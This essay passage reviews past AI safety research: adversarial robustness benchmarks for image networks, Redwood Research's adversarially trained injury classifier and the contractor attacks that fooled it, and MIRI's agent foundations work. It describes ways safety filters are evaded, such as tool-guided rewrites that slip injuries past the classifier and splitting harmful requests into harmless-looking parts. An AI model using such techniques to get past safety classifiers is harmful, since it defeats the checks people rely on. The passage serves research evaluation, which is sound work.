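The mistakes continued after these warnings. In his later talk, Carlini ran the code for a new defense from a top computer security conference. The network got 92% of ordinary images right, and when he ran the paper's own attack, its accuracy rose to 100%, though an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

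### Robust accuracy then and now

RobustBench makes such errors easier to catch. It tests entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a score when somebody finds an attack that works better. These were the best CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 by year of publication, as the leaderboard stood in April 2026:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
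| Mądry and colleagues (conference version, 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best from 2024, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between Mądry's network and the best entry of 2020, but by less than eight points in the next four years. Nobody had beaten the 2024 result by April 2026. Another entry had seemed to beat it with 75.28%, until a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Near the bottom of the list, four defenses score below 2%.

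The robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 of them with networks that had no adversarial training. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks' accuracy averaged 12 points below that of the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. A company that uses a robust network therefore gets more errors on everyday images in exchange for partial protection against an attack it may never face.

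A result from September 2026 may be more encouraging. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reached 76.63% without training on adversarial examples. Their network contains simulated oscillators that tend to synchronize, which may stop a small disturbance from growing. The score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the oscillators start in random states and the team had to use a different version of AutoAttack. It also calls for caution because an earlier defense that relied on a related kind of stability fell from 71.28% on AutoAttack to 64.20% when researchers added attacks made for the network it was based on. Habibi's team checked for misleading gradients, but nobody else seems to have tried to break the defense yet.

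### The complaint about unrealistic attackers

Some researchers criticized the problem itself long before progress slowed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most defense papers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. This criticism came from inside the field, since co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to introduce adversarial training.

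Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to make changes too small to notice. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, wants to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers will tolerate it as long as they can watch the fight. Other attackers can create a completely new input rather than alter an existing one. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small changes to understand how networks work. They asked only that people who claimed to be improving security describe at least one realistic situation in which their limits on the attacker would apply.

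Carlini has since accepted much of this. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022), he looked back on a paper of his that helped make small changes the standard. He thought he should have said clearly that other attacks matter too. He also thought the field still lacked good alternative measures of how much an image had changed. He defended the restriction to small changes by arguing that an attack that succeeds under tight limits will also succeed under looser ones.

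That is a good reason for people who design attacks to use the restriction, but not for people who design defenses. An attack that succeeds under tight limits shows that the network is insecure, whereas a defense that holds under the same limits meets only a minimum requirement and may do little towards meeting the rest. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the protection from adversarial training does not carry over to different kinds of attack. So the stepping stone may not have led as far as Mądry's team hoped, even though the requirement was real.

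### The warning about another decade

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field's prospects have become worse. They say that even the toy problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved, while researchers have moved on to language models, where the problems are harder. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. People still find better attacks than automated methods do, so a defender cannot rely on a program to find the worst case. They warn that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress".

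The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its abstract says more cautiously that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

One of the opposing views Rando and colleagues discuss is that the work has become harder because researchers are finally dealing with real security problems, as Gilmer's team wanted. Rando's team agrees that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can define it exactly. But for scientific understanding they prefer narrow, well-defined problems, because researchers can measure progress on them.

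Another view is that language models may be easier to defend in one respect. An image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model should not give instructions for building explosives in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

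Some people also think that several imperfect safeguards together could make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but worry that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. To those who argue that newer models are already harder to attack, they reply that this may well be true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved and a rare success will matter more as models become more capable.

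The case for combining safeguards seems stronger than they allow. A bank does not need an unbreakable door if breaking in costs more than the thief can steal. But this reasoning fails when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, which is the case that most concerns people who work on AI safety. The new title also goes too far. If models have become harder to attack in typical cases, the field has made some progress, though not the kind the team considers most important.

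### Wrong problem, hard problem or poor measurement

The disappointing record could mean that researchers chose the wrong problem, in which case even a complete solution would not have helped much. It could also mean that the problem was very hard, in which case careful work would still have produced slow gains. Or researchers may have measured their progress badly, and many of the apparent gains should then have disappeared under better tests.

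Poor measurement clearly explains the broken defenses, but not why the sound ones improved so slowly after 2020. That slowdown looks real, because the scores for adversarial training have held up well under better attacks. Mądry's team measured 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and RobustBench lists their network at 44.04%. Most of the leading entries since then have also kept their scores, or nearly so.

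The benchmark also makes networks look worse than they are, because an attack can alter a picture so much that it no longer matches its label. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under attack. They judged 727 invalid, including some that now seemed to show a different animal. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

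They estimate that people would score about 96% on the remaining images. This is a rough figure from a very small study, and it assumes that people would get right every image that the network got right. The comparison also slightly favors people, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. But bad images would have to be far more common than the team found to account for the whole gap.

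Bartoldson's team found more direct evidence that the problem is hard. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. Matching human accuracy would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the team's record-breaking network needed. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude shouldn't be taken literally, and this one assumes that people keep using today's methods. But it is a good reason to doubt that larger versions of the same networks will solve the problem.

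Salvatore and colleagues suggest why it might be hard to defend networks against small perturbations. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently puts in a given class, which is roughly the number of independent ways to vary an image without leaving the set. The set of real photographs of a class such as cats has a dimension of about 20. For an undefended network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the images it confidently labels "cat" fill almost the entire space and include many that look like noise. Any picture of a dog is therefore very close to an image the network would label "cat".

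Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts. This correlation does not prove that large sets cause the weakness, and even the most robust networks had sets far larger than those of real photographs. If the explanation is right, small fixes to an ordinary network were never likely to make it robust.

This doesn't show that people should have known from the start that the problem was too hard. Cryptographers also design systems to withstand the worst possible attack, and they have succeeded. Carlini notes in the 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* that symmetric-key cryptography went from broken ciphers to one that is "basically perfect" in less than six years. Someone in 2017 could reasonably have hoped for similar progress with image classifiers.

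Whether small perturbations were the wrong problem depends on what researchers wanted from studying them. Gilmer's objection is convincing against researchers who promised to protect real systems from attackers they had not described, but weak against those who wanted to know why networks process images so differently from people. Salvatore's team was still learning from the problem in 2026.

Rando and colleagues defend working on a problem that may be too hard. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on a small, precisely defined problem, they have little hope of solving larger and vaguer ones. This is a good reason to treat the failure as a warning about the larger problems, but a less convincing reason to keep working on the same one, because a precisely defined problem can also be harder than the one people need to solve. In this case, the attacker knows all the model's weights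 and can adjust every pixel, and few real attackers can do both. Carlini suggests in his talk that the problem may have been too hard, and advises people working on AI alignment to choose problems that do not require solving this one first.

### Where the agenda went wrong

Full robustness to small changes would have been useful, though less useful than many defense papers implied. People who want one AI system to check another need a checker that the other system cannot easily fool. Carlini also thinks that studying attackers helps with accidents, because a system that a determined attacker cannot cause to misbehave is unlikely to misbehave by chance. But a network that withstood every change of up to 8/255 per pixel could still fail in many other ways.

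The odds looked good enough in 2017 to justify the attempt. Mądry's team had a clear method and a large improvement over undefended networks. Carlini says that the steady gains up to 2020 made even him "pretty optimistic", and that by extrapolating from them he would have expected about 90% by the time of his talk. He said this after the slowdown, when hindsight bias usually makes people think they saw the outcome coming. Like the SAE teams' reports of surprise, his account goes against that bias. He is one of the field's harshest critics, so his optimism suggests that the slowdown was not obvious in advance.

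This agenda had a better way to detect failure than any other considered so far. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers works. DeepMind's SAE researchers could calculate their number accurately but could not interpret it. In image robustness research, everybody knew what robust accuracy meant, but authors often got the number wrong because calculating it required them to search hard for flaws in their own defenses. Somebody else had to attack the defenses, as RobustBench and Carlini's teams eventually did.

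Researchers were slow to respond to the evidence. By early 2018, they could read how seven defenses had failed, yet two years later they were still publishing defenses with the same flaw. Carlini complained in 2020 that reviewers rejected good papers that claimed to stop only a limited kind of attacker, and accepted papers with broader claims that turned out to be false. A field that rewards people this way will produce too many broken defenses even if all its researchers are honest.

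It is harder to say how many people should have stopped when progress slowed after 2020. Some moved to language models and took their methods with them, including adversarial training on text, but the new models were so popular that they might have moved even without the slowdown. A small group could still reasonably work on image perturbations today, especially on new designs like Habibi's. Thousands more papers would be hard to justify unless people learned something from them besides how to gain another point on the leaderboard. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed judging the field by how much it learned instead of how much robustness it gained. By that standard, the field's methods for testing defenses count in its favor.

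Adversarial training was a reasonable bet that has partly achieved its goal. The many weaker defenses are much harder to excuse, at least those published after February 2018, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explained what to check when testing a defense.

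## Redwood Research's injury classifier, a failure that settled little

In mid-2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, began its first research project. It wanted to use adversarial training to build a filter for a language model that would never, as far as anyone could tell, let through a sentence in which somebody gets hurt. Most researchers who defended image classifiers allowed attackers to make only tiny changes to an image, but Redwood let its attackers write whatever they liked. The filter fell well short of the goal, and the team later decided that it had made too many mistakes to learn much about adversarial training from the failure.

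### The filter and the attacks on it

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. The team chose injuries to stand in for catastrophic actions by a future AI system because people can recognize injuries without special training. According to the paper's appendix, injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

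A filter that rejected every sentence would be safe but useless, so the team looked for the strictest threshold that hardly affected the quality of the stories. The final classifier rejected any sentence it scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. People who compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones still preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

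The first classifier trained on 166,210 labeled examples, none of which came from an attack. Contractors then tried to fool it, at first by making up injuries that it would miss. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, paraphrased their successful examples to produce more. In the last round, the contractors rewrote existing descriptions of injuries with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, listing first those that lowered the score most. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new examples replacing an equal number of ordinary ones, so that any improvement would come from better data rather than more data.

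| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a new miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still fool it in under half an hour. The injuries that got past the final classifier also seemed milder. In the worst one the team looked at, a woman who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he is dead too. But a single researcher rated their severity, using ten examples for each classifier.

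The drop from 3.0 to 2.2 injuries is far too small to show an improvement, since the plausible range was 0 to 7.0 for the first classifier and 0 to 5.6 for the last. The random test could hardly have shown an improvement of any size. Even if adversarial training had eliminated random failures, cutting the number of misses from two to zero, the result would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that misses two on average will miss none about 14% of the time by luck. The test already used about 100,000 examples, with at least two people labeling each, and a much larger one would have been expensive.

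Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He had hoped to add several more nines of reliability, going from 99.99% to 99.999% and beyond.

### The retrospective

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, September 2022) gave a franker account on the team's behalf and reported two quick follow-up experiments. The team first checked whether the classifier had learned from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples and found that it mostly had not. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although about two-thirds of them contained injuries. But at the much stricter threshold the project actually used, it caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions.

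Ziegler's colleague Nate Thomas then used the tool to look for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. Two characters are talking fondly about a garden, and the next sentence begins, "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to get through. Quintin Pope, a commenter, found that GPT-3 could identify the injury if he asked it to go through the passage step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had written the example to fool a different model. To show that GPT-3 was more robust, Pope would have had to attack it with the same tool, which he had not done.

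The retrospective also apologized for the tone of Redwood's first post about the results, which the team now considered too positive. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, another member of the team, attributes the tone to pressure he felt to make Redwood look strong and competent while it was competing with Anthropic for staff. He regrets this, and now thinks the project went "surprisingly badly".

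Ziegler corrected the overly positive story, but he also wrote that the team had not "successfully demonstrated a negative result", because poor choices in training could explain the failure. He offered several such choices as informed speculation.

One was Redwood's instruction to its contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that was to describe something that barely counted as an injury. In a typical example, a character only hints that the person she is talking to cut someone's throat the day before. The classifier's training therefore included few blatant cases like the one Thomas found.

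The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. Ziegler suspects the classifier partly learned to recognize the contractors' style. If so, the doubling in the table overstates the improvement, because the team measured it with the same kind of attack.

Finally, he blamed the models and the task. The classifier was small, and the definition of injury was so broad that the classifier could fail by misunderstanding the story. A larger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but that would not have taught Redwood much about alignment, because the worry about advanced AI is that a system will cause harm competently. Ziegler would have preferred a task where failure required capability. He told Filan he would also have trained the classifier on a wider definition of injury than the one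 used to test it, to leave a margin of safety.

The interview covers another mistake, which the retrospective leaves out. Redwood had trained its story generator on the alphabetically first files in an archive, and most of them turned out to be about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. By the time anyone considered fixing this, the team had collected a lot of data with that generator. The random test may therefore have covered a narrower range of injuries than the team intended.

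### How much a failure teaches

Redwood's result was an uninformative failure, one that poor execution could explain. A negative result has to come from a test that would probably have shown success if the method worked. Suppose an observer starts out 40% confident that a method can work, and assumes that a method that can't work will always fail. If a workable method would still fail 80% of the time because of weak execution, then after a failure the observer's confidence should be:

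(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.35

If the execution is strong, and a workable method would fail only 20% of the time, it should be:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.12

Failure of the weak attempt lowers the observer's confidence by five points and failure of the strong one by 28, although both could be reported in the same way. About seven failed weak attempts would provide as much evidence as one failed strong attempt if the weak attempts were independent, but real teams often copy each other's mistakes. Researchers can therefore try an idea many times, give up on it, and still have little evidence that it doesn't work.

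This reasoning is also convenient for a team that has just failed, since every team can find something it did badly. An excuse deserves more credit when there is separate evidence for it. Redwood had some, because its classifier had not learned from its adversarial examples, which made it a poor test of adversarial training whatever its final score. The best evidence would have been a second attempt with the mistakes corrected. When a commenter asked why Redwood had not made one, Ziegler replied that it would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks. That may have been the right decision, but it left the excuse largely untested. DeepMind's SAE researchers produced a stronger negative result, partly because their method still lost after they gave it extra training.

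Ziegler did take Redwood's failure as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness "easily", by which he meant while making lots of mistakes. Anyone who had thought a few thousand examples and a small model would be enough should have changed their mind.

### Fair baselines and missing failures

Even a strong attempt can mislead if researchers compare it with the wrong thing. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a deepfake detector with extra components that analyzed frequencies in the picture. These components gave no detectable benefit once the competing versions were trained in the same way. The full detector had also looked worse than its rival at first, but that gap disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. A mismatch in training can therefore make a useless component look valuable or a decent design look bad. Redwood's first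 classifier was a fair baseline for its later ones because it used the same number of examples.

Weak baselines may be common elsewhere in machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. The review covers one small subfield, so the percentages may not hold for machine learning in general.

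Psychology has a more direct measure of how many negative results go missing. Some journals accept Registered Reports, which are studies they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Part of the gap could come from researchers using the format for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

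According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Journals and conferences often reject them, they take time to write up, few people cite them, and funders prefer successes. Missing failures also distort the arithmetic above. If ten teams try a method and only the one that succeeds publishes, a reader will be far too confident in it, and other teams may spend months repeating a failure they never heard about. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) adds that AI systems used for science learn from the same published record, so they will probably see too few examples of failed ideas.

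Most of the recent remedies are still proposals. *Reproducibility* recommends more funding for conference workshops on negative results. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a track for papers that correct earlier ones, because the big conferences have no official process for publishing corrections. This would help with false claims of success, but less with failures that nobody wrote up. Registered Reports address that problem more directly, since researchers know before they begin that they can publish a failure.

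Redwood's case shows how the incentives affect even people who mean to be honest. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, whose abstract reports the doubled attack times. The paper does say that failures remained, but the discovery that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples came later, in a forum post. That may be the most useful finding for someone planning a similar project.

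### Was it a reasonable attempt?

A filter that reliably prevented a hard-to-define kind of harm would have been valuable. Ziegler thinks it would have been the first demonstration of its kind and would probably have required new techniques. But the injury task was a poor stand-in for the real danger, because the team could have reduced failures just by using a bigger model. Someone could have noticed this before the project began.

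The project's odds of success are harder to defend. By 2021 the most robust image networks could withstand attacks on only about two-thirds of the pictures in a standard test, even when the attacker could make only tiny changes. Redwood's attackers could write anything, but its filter was allowed to reject many harmless sentences, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture. A sensible researcher could have thought the project unlikely to succeed and still wanted somebody to try it.

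Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the retrospective appeared, later called the classifier "a reasonable project to work towards". He mostly praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results. He did not say what chance of success he would have given the project beforehand. He had also commented on a draft of the retrospective, so he was not a complete outsider.

The project took a lot of staff time for a first attempt. About six people worked on it at the start, and more joined over the first six months before the team shrank to four. Shlegeris now wishes that Redwood had assumed its first paper would go badly and begun with a one-month project. This is good advice even for a team that goes on to succeed, so it doesn't depend much on hindsight.

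The team was weakest at detecting failure. Timing the attacks was a good test, and it showed that the classifier was still easy to fool. But the random test could barely detect an improvement, and the team didn't check whether the classifier had learned from its adversarial examples until after publishing the paper. If it had checked after the first few thousand examples, it might have switched to a larger model or changed the contractors' instructions.

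Redwood only sometimes followed the evidence in deciding what to work on. In late 2021 it decided that the project had gone well and started a second line of research, in interpretability. Shlegeris now calls that judgment perhaps "a little premature". After the disappointing results, Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which suited the team's need to learn faster. Ziegler still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare disasters. The failure was weak evidence against the method, so it gave him little reason to change his mind.

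## Two programmes at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Redwood described its mistakes in enough detail for outsiders to argue about why its classifier failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, began a programme in 2017 but kept most of it private, so outsiders can't examine it in the same way. In December 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Some readers thought he meant agent foundations, the mathematical research that had been MIRI's main focus from 2013 until the newer programme became the main focus, but MIRI had not given up agent foundations.

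### What agent foundations was meant to achieve

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the older agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Before anyone built a machine smarter than people, they wanted to work out what it means for a machine to reason and decide well. They argued that testing alone would not make such a machine safe, because it might behave well in every test and then find a strategy that no tester had imagined.

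Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for how theory could help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer can search that many moves, but Shannon's description gave programmers a clear idea of what they were trying to approximate with their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description like this for intelligence in general.

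One obstacle was that the best existing theories put the reasoner outside the world. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, an ideal reasoner predicts what comes next in a stream of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives simpler programs more weight. But a real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which worlds those are, how to weight them, and how to score the system's performance. They called this problem naturalized induction.

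Another problem was ontology identification. Suppose somebody wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The machine learns a model of the world based on quantum physics, in which nothing is labeled "carbon atom". It has to find the atoms in that model before it can pursue the goal. If the goal involved something like "flourishing humans", finding them in the model would be much harder.

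Soares and Fallenstein expected solutions to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". Much of the later disagreement about agent foundations is over whether they were right.

### Logical induction

The best-known result is in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper addresses a third problem from the agenda, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove.

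Ordinary probability theory can't do this. Its laws require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then it follows logically from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2, so:

P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1

A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be certain of every mathematical truth from the start. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but that answer violates the laws.

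Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this standard with a weaker one based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share that day. Each trader follows a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. The reasoner meets the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

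Suppose the reasoner prices every statement of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell one share in each, waiting for earlier statements to settle to limit the risk. About one statement in ten is true, so the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps the other 10. After 1,000 digits the profit is about $100 and still growing. To pass, the reasoner must eventually bring its prices close to 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

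This adapts an argument for probability theory by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who showed that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Garrabrant's team required protection only against betting strategies that can be computed efficiently, and proved that an algorithm can provide it. The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders, pools their trades, and each day searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

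Researchers had been listing properties of good mathematical guesswork since at least 1950, and many of them turned out to follow from this one test. A reasoner that passes the test learns patterns among statements long before it can prove the statements one by one. It also learns what its own beliefs are, without the paradoxes that usually arise when a system reasons about itself, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

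The algorithm was still not useful in practice. It wastes computing power, it cannot direct its computation to particular questions, and the proofs mostly guarantee good behavior only in the very long run. A reasoner could pass the test and still give very inaccurate probabilities for longer than anybody would wait. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". But they had partly solved a problem that MIRI had named two years earlier, which is clear evidence that the agenda could produce results, though much weaker evidence about whether such results would make AI safer.

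### The programme MIRI kept private

In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI said it was starting to explore new directions while continuing with agent foundations. Soares (2018) gave the fullest public account of the new work in *2018 Update*. The work's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for powerful AI. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps to reduce its errors, and it produces systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI wanted a method that was just as general but that people could understand and direct from the beginning.

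The work needed more programmers than agent foundations did. MIRI's staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI before Redwood, said in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his part involved various kinds of math and implementation. Outsiders learned little else about the technical content.

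Soares favoured secrecy partly because an insight into how to direct an AI system might also help somebody build a more powerful one, and it is hard to tell in advance which insights will do so. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas for this reason, and reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares also thought that writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped hardly anyone. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and wrote that MIRI would probably feel the full effect of most of these problems.

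He was optimistic about the work itself, writing in November 2018 that "None of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped that it would eventually help with the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also said that while working on the new directions he had solved the original version of a problem from agent foundations, and that a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually".

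By the end of 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares explained in an update (MIRI, 2020) that neither he nor Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time left before very powerful AI. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and others still had some hope for the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the project.

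### How one failure became two

Soares wrote that he was describing MIRI's "non-public-facing research". In the same update, MIRI highlighted two new pieces of public work that continued agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant developed a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel studied how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI also wrote in its newsletter that it was scaling back the directions described in 2018, and did not mention cutting agent foundations.

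The confusion is understandable. Soares had called the newer work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and had said that people who were not excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new directions either. When he announced the failure, he described the project as a search for new "foundations". The same few people led both programmes, and outsiders knew only one of the programmes well.

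After the update, a forum user wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions but still pursuing agent foundations. The user explained that by "agent foundations" they had meant any research into the basic nature of agency, which would include the private programme. The disagreement was partly about what the term meant, but a reader who saw only the first comment could easily conclude that logical induction and all similar work had failed.

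The correction was right about what Soares had said, but it does not show that MIRI's leaders still had high hopes for agent foundations. MIRI gave both programmes only smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022, and it no longer knew of any research direction, including its own, that it thought offered significant hope. People who say that MIRI lost confidence in agent foundations are therefore roughly right, but the phrase "largely failed" is not evidence for this. Losing hope in nearly all research on a problem is also weaker evidence about any one approach than abandoning that approach for a better one would be.

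### What a funder wrote in 2016

We have an unusually good record of what informed outsiders thought of agent foundations before its results were known, because a major funder published its doubts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 instead.

MIRI picked five of its best recent results for Open Philanthropy to review. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, reviewed the work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student whom it hired. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' view was roughly that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

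Logical induction, the result that later changed Open Philanthropy's mind, got the least scrutiny. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for it to remain confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Only Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, assessed it after a presentation.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because the reviewers did not have time for enough discussion. If that was true, the reviews should count for little. Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of important work in this style and 95% of unimportant work. An observer who was 50% confident that the work was important should then drop only to about 46% after an unimpressed review. But any group with an unusual approach can say this about its critics. MIRI's prediction was a good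 reason to look for better evidence, but it was not itself evidence that the work was important.

The advisers' doubts about relevance have held up better than their estimate of MIRI's productivity. They generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, companies build all the leading models with deep learning. The advisers did not claim to know this would happen, but it has made the scenario in which they expected agent foundations to be least useful much more likely.

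Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway because it was unsure of its own judgment. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about its research. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early writing on the problem and the people it had drawn into the field. It warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

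### Dewey's 10%

Dewey (2017) gave his own view of the largest part of the agent foundations agenda, which includes logical induction, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, published in July. He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and other people had done relatively little alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other approaches would probably make the theory unnecessary.

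His main reason was that he couldn't find any case where a complete theoretical description of ideal reasoning had helped somebody fix or design a real AI system. He thought early versions of the theory should already be useful for existing systems if mature versions were going to be useful for later ones. He also expected that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of would work better and suit the methods most AI researchers already used.

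Soares replied in the comments that theory often guides people's choice of tools, even if they never apply it directly. His example was Bayesian probability, which helps researchers justify methods that only approximate it. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. This is a reasonable account of how agent foundations could help, but it doesn't include the example Dewey asked for of this kind of theory improving a modern system.

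Dewey was also worried that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, even though some took up other problems that MIRI had raised. He noticed a weakness in this argument, which is that experts can ignore good work because it comes from outside their profession. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made an important advance in the philosophy of decision-making, but few professional philosophers had taken that up either.

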